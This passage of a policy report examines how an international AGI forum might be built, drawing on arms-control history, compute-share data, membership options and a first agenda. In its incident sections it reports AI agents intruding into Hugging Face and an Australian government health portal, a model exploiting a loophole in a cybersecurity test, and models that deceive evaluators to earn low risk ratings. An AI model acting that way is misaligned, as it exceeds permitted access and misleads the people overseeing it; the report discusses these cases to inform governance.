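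Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's seems too strong. The 1987 treaty counts against it, as does the later START I treaty, which Wasil and colleagues say let American and Russian inspectors stay around the clock at certain sites and check every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item.

The theory explains the atomic talks well. A survey of Soviet uranium and factories would have met the American need for transparency, but it would also have given American bombers a target list. The theory also explains why the test ban covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban on germ weapons fits the theory only if cheating promised little advantage, as American officials then assumed.

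Judgements of the danger can also change faster than the danger itself. Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide incompetence, and that inspectors would do little harm. Vaynman has since argued in a book that uncertainty from new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The Soviet offer to join the IAEA, two years after Stalin's death, fits her argument.

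### Telling military from civilian uses

A second theory from political science explains the outcome of talks by how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and by how deeply the technology is embedded in armed forces and the economy. Being "dual-use" predicts very little on its own, because almost every military technology has some civilian use. Inspectors must look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply embedded.

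| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely is it used? | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | For a few tasks | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Best prospects, with or without inspectors |
| With difficulty | For a few tasks | Nuclear fuel | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
| Easily | Almost everywhere | Warships | Agreement possible through spying or restricted inspections |
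| With difficulty | Almost everywhere | Cyber weapons | A "dead zone" |

A test of the theory covered 24 technologies, split into 29 episodes because some changed category over time. Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

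Space technology moved from the best category to the worst. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident it could recognise an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies relied on satellites for much of their work. This change helps to explain why progress stalled after 1967. Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle.

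A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the first strategic arms talks succeeded in 1972, and the two theories explain the change differently. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. Under the dual-use theory, the later talks succeeded because military and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. By then, military missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used launch pads. An American intelligence estimate from 1962 supports the dual-use theory. It reported that analysts had found the main Soviet space facilities, but that the military and space programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. Better satellites presumably still helped with counting the silos.

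On this theory, AI belongs in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and an inspector might have to examine its inner workings to find out which. Armies and companies are also putting AI into so many other systems that such an inspection could expose a great deal about those systems. The theory's conclusion is that controls on military AI face insurmountable challenges, and that governments should instead regulate behaviour, because they can see its effects. That approach would work poorly for a system that might escape control, because governments would often detect a violation only after the damage was done.

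That conclusion assumes a rule that limits military uses and leaves civilian ones alone. A limit on training the most capable models could cover both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicle, which would have been easy to check but very expensive. A limit on the largest training runs would sacrifice less because it would leave most AI alone, but it would still mean giving up some medical and scientific progress and some profit.

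Any one of three changes would move AI out of the dead zone. Developers could do frontier training at a few large sites kept separate from other military and commercial work, much as nuclear plants are. Military systems could come to need visibly different hardware, as missiles came to need silos. Better monitoring could confirm one fact about a data centre without exposing the rest. Cheaper training would have the opposite effect, because there would be more sites to inspect.

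### Would a treaty arrive in time?

Suppose an AGI forum first met in January 2027 and moved at the speed of one of the five treaties. The table shows when governments would agree on a text and when it would take effect.

| Pace | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Biological weapons ban | Late 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| Test ban | Early 2032 | Spring 2032 |
| Blinding lasers | Spring 2033 | Early 2036 |
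| Outer space | Late 2034 | Mid-2035 |

If AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang claims, none of these five speeds is fast enough. If it arrives by the end of 2028, there would be time to agree on a text at the IAEA's pace, but not to bring a treaty into force. If it arrives at the end of 2030, a treaty at the IAEA's pace would be in force, and one at the pace of the biological ban would have just opened for signature. By the end of 2035, there would be time to agree on a text at any of the five speeds, though the treaty slowest to take effect would still need more ratifications. If AGI arrives around mid-century, there would be time for one failed attempt and a second try.

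The IAEA's speed is the least likely to carry over to talks on AGI, because its founders asked no one to give up a weapon. If those talks took 7.7 years, the median for all nine efforts, they would produce a text in late 2034. For people who expect AGI soon, the comparison favours voluntary rules, which can be ready within months, and a treaty text drafted before the leading powers want one, like the test-ban draft of 1962.

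### Do the comparisons mislead?

Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks comparing AGI with weapons leads people to the wrong historical precedents. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), she classes AGI as an information technology, like the internet or radio. It does no physical harm until someone connects it to a pipeline or a weapon, or uses it to influence a person's beliefs. Arms control has usually relied on outsiders being able to count or watch things such as warheads and tests. She finds at most informal cooperation on information technologies, and no international limits on industrial automation, which armies have used since the Second World War. She expects norms and regulation for AGI rather than anything like the non-proliferation treaty.

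She is right that the cyber talks deserve more attention from people who want an IAEA for AI, but her division has exceptions. States have coordinated telecommunications through an international union since 1865, and its radio regulations are a binding treaty. Autonomous weapons, which she lists as a physical technology, are covered only by a voluntary declaration. Frontier models also need large data centres, which are easier to find than a hacker's laptop.

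Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons changed war profoundly and most other things very little, while early computers changed many things slightly. They expect AI's effects to be both deep and broad, which would leave it without a close precedent. For Vermeer, the right model depends on how dangerous AI is and what it takes to build. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear institutions are a reasonable guide. If it is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering is a closer match, and if the risks are small, the looser governance of the internet may be enough.

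Hatz gives the best reply to the critics. In Hatz's account, researchers borrow nuclear history's vocabulary for describing rivalry, look for mistakes to avoid, and use its boldest proposals to widen the range of options people will discuss, but mostly do not treat it as a blueprint. A nuclear policy that plainly would not work for software can still be instructive, because working out why it would fail shows what software would require.

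This reply is persuasive about mechanisms but weaker about outcomes. The problem of stages in 1946, for example, did not depend on uranium and could recur with AI. But the IAEA's survival does not show that an AI agency would survive, and that serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium mines is only a small argument for international ownership of data centres. Hatz adds that AI may change so quickly that the most useful comparison shifts before researchers can publish it.

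### Limits of the evidence

Four of the five treaties date from between 1956 and 1972 and involved the same two rivals, so the evidence for the importance of agreement among leading powers comes largely from one relationship in one period. Both countries had come to fear nuclear war, and that fear may have produced the narrow agendas and private bargaining as well as the treaties.

Anyone who fills in a comparison table knows how the talks ended, and may call an agenda narrow because the talks succeeded. The space treaty, for example, could be classified either way. The dual-use theory has the same problem, since its creators also had to judge which technologies were easy to tell apart. Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are still only three settings. The table has 14 rows and at least six possible explanations,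 several of which are present in the same cases, so it can provide evidence against an explanation but cannot prove one.

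## Who would belong to an AGI forum

Talks between states have mostly succeeded when the leading powers agreed, so anyone planning an AGI forum has to identify those powers. Nobody can measure a country's progress towards AGI directly, but researchers can estimate how much computing power it has.

### How many states hold most of the compute

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements and other public records. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance and China about 15 percent. On these figures, the two states together have about 90 percent of the world's AI compute.

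The number of members needed to reach 95 percent depends on how the last tenth is divided among the other states. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the European Union less than 5 percent and the rest of the world 5 percent. Admitting the EU as a single member would therefore bring the total to just under 95 percent. If states joined individually, it would take two more members with 3 percent each, making four in all, or five more with 1 percent each, making seven.

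A newer estimate puts the combined share of the United States and China lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from an American research organisation, uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72 percent of the compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Together they hold about 82 percent, so other states would have to add 8 points to reach 90 percent, or 13 to reach 95 percent. The ranges in the table assume that each additional state holds between 1 and 3 percent.

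| Count | States for 75% | States for 90% | States for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2026 | 2 | 5 to 10 | 7 to 15 |

Neither row is exact. Pilz and colleagues think their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. The American share also seems to be growing. The United States took 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's findings.

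Still, a group smaller than the G20 could cover nearly all the hardware. The United States and China alone may cover almost all training of frontier models. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

### What the count misses

A chip's location does not show who uses it. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. The American rule of 16 November also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. None of the five is a leading AI power, but a limit on Chinese training runs could fail if their governments ignored it.

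Ownership complicates the count further. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and run it with American companies, according to Epoch AI, so both the Emirati and American governments could claim to speak for it. Counting by company headquarters can also give a very different result from counting by territory. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. They warn that neither kind of link proves that a government is in control.

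The most important omission is probably Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but a count by location credits those chips to the countries that buy them. Taiwan is not a UN member and China claims it as its own territory, so offering it a seat as a state could keep China away. APEC, whose summit brought Trump and Xi to Shenzhen, avoids this problem by calling its members "economies" and admitting Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei". A forum on AGI could do the same. The Netherlands would also deserve a seat, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

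Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute partly credits distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

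Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Its users may live in countries with very little of the world's compute. A forum of the largest chip owners could slow the training of the next such model, but would have little influence over copies already in circulation.

Finally, the count leaves out countries that face the risks without building the technology. An Oxford study, described in the Croatian trade-press article *Globalna AI računalna središta* (Bug), found data centres capable of training or running AI in only 33 countries, which would leave about 160 UN members with none. They could still suffer from an AI-designed pathogen or a cyber attack by runaway agents, but they would have no say in how much risk the others took if only chip owners had seats.

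### Four possible memberships

The four main options differ in how quickly they could work, how many countries would accept them, and which of these actors they would include.

| Membership | Speed | Legitimacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Fastest to start | Weak | Most compute, but not TSMC or many rented data centres |
| States with frontier developers or key parts of the chip supply | Fairly fast, once they settle who belongs | Moderate | Nearly all the hardware |
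| All UN members | Quick to convene, slow to agree | Strongest | Nearly every country, if the United States attends |
| Small council inside a universal assembly | Slow to set up, faster afterwards | Fairly strong | Best, if both powers join |

A forum of just the United States and China already exists in outline. American officials have promoted it, and Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested topics including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Either would harm both governments, so they have something to discuss even while they compete. But a quarrel over tariffs could stop the talks at any time, and nobody else has authorised the two to decide for the world. China is not asking for a two-country arrangement either, and its foreign ministry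 spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue but said the UN should have the central role.

A small group of important states would add some of the missing suppliers. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the best argument for such a group, although they do not propose a membership list. They think a non-proliferation regime with agreed norms of use may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, and that the few chokepoints in the chip supply could help enforce rules. Such a regime would need the suppliers to join first. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) describes the State Department's Pax Silica initiative as allied coordination on semiconductors and critical minerals. This initiative could provide some of the contacts.

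Countries outside such a group would have good reason to call it a cartel. India made a similar complaint about nuclear safeguards in the 1950s. The membership could also go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment describes the American lead as fragile and notes that Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers. A formula for membership would adapt to such changes better than a fixed list of countries.

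China and many campaigners prefer the UN, and Jerome Glenn's panel wanted the General Assembly to take up AGI. The UN can organise a meeting fairly quickly, since the Global Dialogue first met less than a year after the Assembly created it. But that meeting did not include the United States, which has about three-quarters of the compute. Aneja and Gupta do not want a forum built around American and British priorities, but they accept that a forum cannot entirely sidestep the United States.

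A layered body would try to combine these advantages. All members would meet as an assembly, and a council would handle most of the work, much as the IAEA's Board does with its designated and elected seats. People who want an IAEA for AI are in effect proposing this structure. If the council copied the Board's current proportions, 13 states would qualify by capability and the other members would elect 22 more. Those 13 seats would be enough to cover 90 percent of compute on either count in the table, with at least three left for chip suppliers or hosts of rented data centres.

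This seems the best permanent arrangement, but it is a poor way to begin if AGI is only a year or two away. Governments would fight over the formula, and poorer countries might suspect that the assembly was there to approve what the council had already decided. The United States might also refuse to join anything that looked like global governance.

### Companies

Companies own most of the machines used for advanced AI, which was not true of early nuclear technology. Pilz and colleagues found that industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

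The main owners and the main developers overlap only partly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Of these, only Google and Meta are also main owners. To include every main owner and developer, a forum would have to invite eight American companies as well as the Chinese ones.

If companies were full members, they could commit themselves directly, without waiting for a legislature. The International Labour Organization offers a precedent, as it has given employers and unions votes alongside governments since 1919. But employers and unions have opposing interests, whereas AI companies would be voting on limits to their own products with no equivalent group to oppose them. Beijing would also probably see eight American companies as eight extra American votes.

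If the forum treated companies only as regulated parties, diplomats would be writing rules for systems they don't understand, and would know about accidents only if companies told their governments. AI companies could help negotiators, as the chemical industry did with its practice inspections. But they could also use that help to steer the rules, by persuading officials that the only practical checks are the ones companies already perform.

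A company's interests can also be hard to separate from its government's. ChinaTalk reports that about a week after the November chip rule, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during an unresolved scandal over diverted chips and espionage. ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Keeping Nvidia out of a forum would do little to reduce its influence if the American delegation represented its interests.

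Companies would probably work best as non-voting advisers who must answer technical questions and disclose what they stand to gain. The International Telecommunication Union similarly lets companies join its technical work, while only states vote on treaties. Independent experts would need enough access to contradict the companies, or the forum would be better informed but end up serving the companies' interests.

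### Scientists and civil society

Scientists can supply some independent knowledge, although many leading AI researchers work for the companies developing the technology. National loyalties can also affect scientists' judgment, as they did when American and Soviet seismologists argued over test-ban data. A forum could reduce both problems by choosing scientists from many countries and letting them publish findings that governments cannot edit.

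The July 2026 UN Dialogue opened with a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel. Aneja and Gupta write that the report and the discussions recognised a growing gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks, but they fault both for seldom naming those responsible. Scientists may find it easier to agree on a general warning than on a judgement about a named developer, but such a judgement would be more useful to a forum on AGI.

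Civil society groups welcomed the Dialogue but were disappointed by how little they could do there. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, more speaking roles, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and consultations online and in each region. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that participants at a separate meeting immediately afterwards wanted more openness about how the agenda was set, and inclusion that went beyond symbolic participation.

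At that meeting the co-chairs said there were 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, though later accounts give a higher number. High attendance is weak evidence of influence. Civil society had sent the largest share of the written submissions, but Aneja and Gupta thought it unclear how far the suggestions would be used. They want formal channels for evidence from affected communities, and regional bodies that meet regularly and help set the central forum's priorities.

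Campaign groups want a larger role, but a forum on AGI could not give them everything they want. Delegates would have to meet in private to discuss how to test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons. The rest of the agenda need not be secret, and the forum could require its council to respond publicly to written evidence, which would give campaigners more influence than a three-minute speech.

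### Rivals at the start or later

Some people would rather begin with allies. States that already trust each other can share test results and draft a text sooner, while a rival that took part might learn secrets or block progress. Going ahead without the Soviets probably helped bring them into the IAEA. Supporters can also argue that the American lead in compute gives China a reason to join later.

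However, the IAEA asked its founders to give up very little, so they lost nothing by starting alone. Members of an AGI forum could lose more by starting alone if it asked them to slow down. If Chinese developers are six and a half months behind, a six-month pause by the United States and its allies would use up almost the whole lead. American officials would be unlikely to accept such a pause unless China took part. Excluding China could also lead to two forums, since China has already proposed its own AI organisation. The Soviet boycott of the first UN space committee in 1958 shows how little a body can do when one of the two main powers refuses to attend.

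The Chinese and American governments' statements leave some room for compromise, and neither government is demanding a forum that excludes the other. China wants what Guo called a fairer system under the UN, but it also supports direct talks with Washington based on respect and reciprocity. The American government has accepted those talks, though it rejects global governance of AI.

For many people in poorer countries, the rivalry matters less than whether countries outside it get a say. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that the work ahead included deeper regional inclusion and capacity building. The five civil society coalitions, one of them the Global South Alliance, want developing countries to take an active part in writing the norms. They also point out that 2.2 billion people are still offline and largely missing from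 AI training data. These countries have differing interests, though. India and Saudi Arabia plan very large data centres, and may come to see limits on compute much as the United States does.

The best compromise is probably to include both powers from the start and add other states in steps. The founding text would set the date and formula for the first enlargement. Allies could still meet separately to prepare their positions. The UN space committee's first enlargement came quickly because the Soviets refused to attend without it. El Salvador could not put that kind of pressure on an AGI forum, so it would need the enlargement promised in writing before the two powers had settled the rules between themselves.

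## What an AGI forum would discuss first

Earlier talks made two opposite mistakes in ordering their agendas. In 1946 the American plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, the disclosure that Moscow feared most. The negotiators of the biological weapons ban left inspections for later, and states are still arguing about them. An AGI forum should therefore start with subjects that require states to reveal little, but put the harder ones on its agenda from the beginning and set dates for them.

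The superpowers followed roughly this order in 1963. According to China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), they agreed in June on a direct link between Moscow and Washington because slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The link, an encrypted telegraph line often called the red telephone, opened in August, the same month they signed the test ban treaty. The link limited no weapons and may not have made the treaty any easier to reach, but the two governments could agree on it without settling anything else.

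The table arranges six possible subjects from least to most demanding.

| Subject | What a state must reveal | What it must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and risk levels | Which dangers worry it | Almost nothing |
| Notice of serious incidents | That a system failed, and what it reached | Some secrecy |
| Exchange of testing methods | Which dangers it can detect | Some technical advantage |
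| Agreed danger thresholds | Test results for unreleased models | Freedom to judge its own models alone |
| Limits on automated AI research | How its developers use AI to build AI | Speed, and perhaps a lead |
| Sharing of benefits | Little | Money, compute and some control over who has the technology |

### Terms, notices and tests

In late September 2026, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China begin with a common language for AI risk. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. According to the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026), he wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. He says neither country would have to share core technology or model parameters.

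Researchers have already done some of this work. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, says they have held 14 rounds since 2019. Each side has published three reports on terminology.

Even definitions can cause trouble, though. Dong Ting (2025), a researcher at the same centre, argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk by promoting whichever account suits them, but considers this rivalry a necessary way of learning. In September, for example, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, included a threat to the security of China's political regime among his six principal risks, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. American diplomats would probably resist that category, as they resisted the Russian term "information security" in the cyber talks. The forum could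 avoid the dispute by first defining only technical events, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission.

The United States has proposed an incident notification mechanism, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that learns from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But a regular schedule helps less when one side wants to protest by missing a meeting. China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

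No major government openly objects to incident notices, but governments need reports from their own companies before they can send notices to each other. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes how far the two countries have got. A task force that President Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to assess AI risks and recommend a federal role, and VOA expects it to review incident reporting. New Chinese guidelines call for warning and emergency-response systems but leave the details to government agencies. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told China Central Television that he understood the US-China channel was already running. If so, it may have started before either government has a reliable supply of reports to send.

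Exchanging testing methods has more backers and more opponents. Besides Bessent, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants a working group in which each country explains how it uses tests and restrictions to pace development. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This prospect may persuade Congress, but it would also give Beijing a reason to send delegates with little to say. VOA notes that Trump does not want to share the American technological lead.

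Zheng Youde (2026), a Chinese commentator writing for the business outlet Yicai, would exclude model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data from any exchange. The Center for American Progress would share more, and wants both governments to declare that research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and on controlling models is a public good. By Zheng's summary, they would share such research only where the gain in safety clearly exceeded the danger of spreading new abilities. This test is sensible, but each government would apply it to its own secrets and could nearly always find a reason not to share them.

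### Two incidents and a 72-hour clock

The forum could require notice of a serious incident within 72 hours. The European Union's data-protection law already sets the same deadline for companies to report a breach, counted from when they become aware of it. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much the starting point matters.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the intrusion at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. China Central Television reports that an agent entered the health data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, in June. OpenAI noticed the intrusion during a review in August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The broadcaster gives only the months of the intrusion and its discovery, so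 the delays in the table are ranges.

| | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI's discovery | 20 July | August |
| First notice | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 10 September, by OpenAI |
| Event to OpenAI's discovery | 7 to 9 days | 32 to 91 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to notice | Notice came 4 days earlier | 10 to 40 days |
| Event to notice | 3 to 5 days | 72 to 101 days |
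| Deadline if the clock starts at the event | 14 to 16 July | 4 June to 3 July |
| Deadline if it starts at OpenAI's discovery | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September |

A reporting deadline counted from the incident would have required OpenAI to report both incidents before it knew about them. The deadline should therefore be counted from discovery, but that rule alone would not have helped Australia much. Its government would have heard about the intrusion 7 to 37 days sooner, but still at least 35 days after it happened.

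A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also favours a company that does not look hard for incidents. The forum could fix this by requiring developers to review their agents' activity on a schedule. If OpenAI had found the Australian intrusion within 30 days and reported it within another three, Australia would have known by 2 August at the latest, 39 days earlier than it did. Frequent reviews cost money, and a company running millions of agents would have to automate most of them, perhaps with other AI systems.

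The Hugging Face case also shows that a victim may discover an attack without knowing who did it. The victim should have to report an intrusion within 72 hours of finding it, and the developer should have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect its own system. If developers could wait until they were certain, they could prolong their investigations for weeks. Zheng recommends separating observed facts from judgements about risk. A notice could do this by listing what an agent reached and leaving the discussion of what that means for later.

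The forum would also have to decide which incidents are serious. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both cases involved such access. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and neither case clearly meets that standard. The lower threshold would produce many trivial notices, but the higher one would exclude the near-accidents from which governments could learn with the least harm.

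A channel between Washington and Beijing might not have carried notice of either incident, however low the threshold for reporting. In July an American company's agents attacked another American company, and in June the victim was Australian. These incidents are a good practical reason for a forum to have more than two members, and for members to share lessons from domestic accidents.

### Risk levels and red lines

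A red line is a limit that nobody may cross under any circumstances. Liu thinks AI is changing too quickly for governments to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, so he prefers a system in which the strength of the response depends on the level of risk. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which its cybersecurity standards committee released in September, takes a similar approach. According to Zheng, it grades risk by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread.

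Many scientists want fixed limits on AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025 calling for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design. Later that year, an open letter called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discusses the letter and argues that safety should come first.

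The best argument for a red line is that governments can't weaken it quietly. With a five-level scale, a company in a race will be tempted to report a level-four result as level three, and its government may agree. A red line is also easier for the public to understand. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, which CISS calls a clear red line. That agreement fits in a sentence and doesn't require anyone to measure what a model can do. Most proposed limits on training do require this. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said no system should improve itself without explicit human approval, but a company could satisfy that by having an engineer click "approve" once a week.

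Liu's scale is also vulnerable to risks that tests do not detect. Qi Haotian (2025), a political scientist at Peking University, classifies AI risks by how identifiable they are as well as how severe. Technical faults tend to be easy to identify, while dangers that arise from complex interactions over a long time are not. China's framework warns of models that deceive their evaluators. A model that did this well would receive a low rating and therefore only a low-level response.

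The two proposals partly overlap, because Liu also wants agreement on when training should stop, and such a limit is a red line. Li Yan, who heads an institute on technology and cybersecurity within CICIR, suggests in an essay for the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that a multilateral framework could draw red lines. The biologists at Asilomar used both methods, grading most experiments by risk and ruling out a few altogether.

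An AGI forum could copy this by grading most risks and keeping a short list of acts that it rules out at every level. The list should contain only mistakes that nobody could correct, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and limits on release until the two countries have restored a minimum of trust. That seems right for new limits on training, but the nuclear limit already exists, so the forum could put it on the list at its first meeting.

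To apply either method, governments would need to know what developers' unreleased models can do. The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow down. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows particular dangerous abilities. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules do not give outside evaluators an ongoing presence in laboratories. American regulations do not require Amodei's system either. Both countries would have to change their practices before they could compare results.

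### Limits on automated research

A limit on AI systems that do AI research would address the event Amodei fears most, but it has the least official support. According to Mint's *AI race*, the Chinese framework says that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should monitor whether it could exceed human control. The framework is only guidance and sets no limit.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments both rejected an AI slowdown before they met in September. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", China's foreign ministry called the American companies' warnings fearmongering, and Chinese state media called the idea of a slowdown a Cold War playbook. The Cold War complaint has some basis, because Amodei also supports chip controls meant to widen the American lead, as Mint's *As Trump dismisses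 AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* points out. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether he would still want a pause if China were ahead.

Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, gave another reason for reluctance. He said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worry American ones. If other Chinese executives agree, warnings from American companies will not persuade them, and the forum would do better to start with evidence from Chinese models. Mint's article mentions one case, in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole during a cybersecurity test.

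These difficulties give negotiators a reason to leave limits on research off the agenda. A narrow forum on terms, notices and tests could probably agree on something within a year or two, whereas one that opened with limits on research might never adopt an agenda. But developers could automate their research while the narrow forum met for years, and its members would have a channel for reporting what happened but no agreed limits on the research.

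Negotiators can keep the agenda narrow and still cover the main danger. One Chinese expert, in an essay summarised by Concordia AI, wants the US-China dialogue to stay within high-risk subjects, including loss of control over autonomous systems. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. The forum could adopt her list and agree in advance that a particular test result would move limits on research to the top of the agenda within, say, 30 days. States would be promising to discuss a limit while the evidence was still recent, without having to accept one.

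### What developing states would get

A forum on safety alone would offer little to a country that has no frontier developer and few data centres. Zheng cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises global economic output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040 if countries close the digital gap and adopt suitable policies. Governments that expect to miss most of this gain will not put much effort into talks about slowing it down.

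Li Yan proposes that China and the United States support computing infrastructure and training in poorer countries through the UN. She argues that this is morally right and also serves the two countries' own interests, because countries with weak rules could endanger everyone. For example, a hostile developer could rent a data centre in such a country, and the forum's members would want the local government to notice.

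The IAEA's founders offered technical help to countries that accepted safeguards, and a forum on AGI could offer a similar bargain. Members would receive incident warnings, safety tools and subsidised computing time, and would report accidents and the largest users of their data centres. Liu already suggests turning mature safety tools into public goods. American officials would object to anything that helped China get around chip controls. They could accept offers of computing time more easily than offers of chips, because a supplier can cut off a customer who misuses computing time.

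India would probably find this offer too small, and a larger one could spread dangerous abilities, much as Atoms for Peace spread nuclear know-how. The forum should still start paying for modest benefits in its first year, even though full sharing is the most expensive item on the list. It should not make progress on either safety or benefits depend on agreement about the other. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tied arguments over inspections to those over trade in equipment, and delegates can use either one to hold up the other.

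### Where military uses belong

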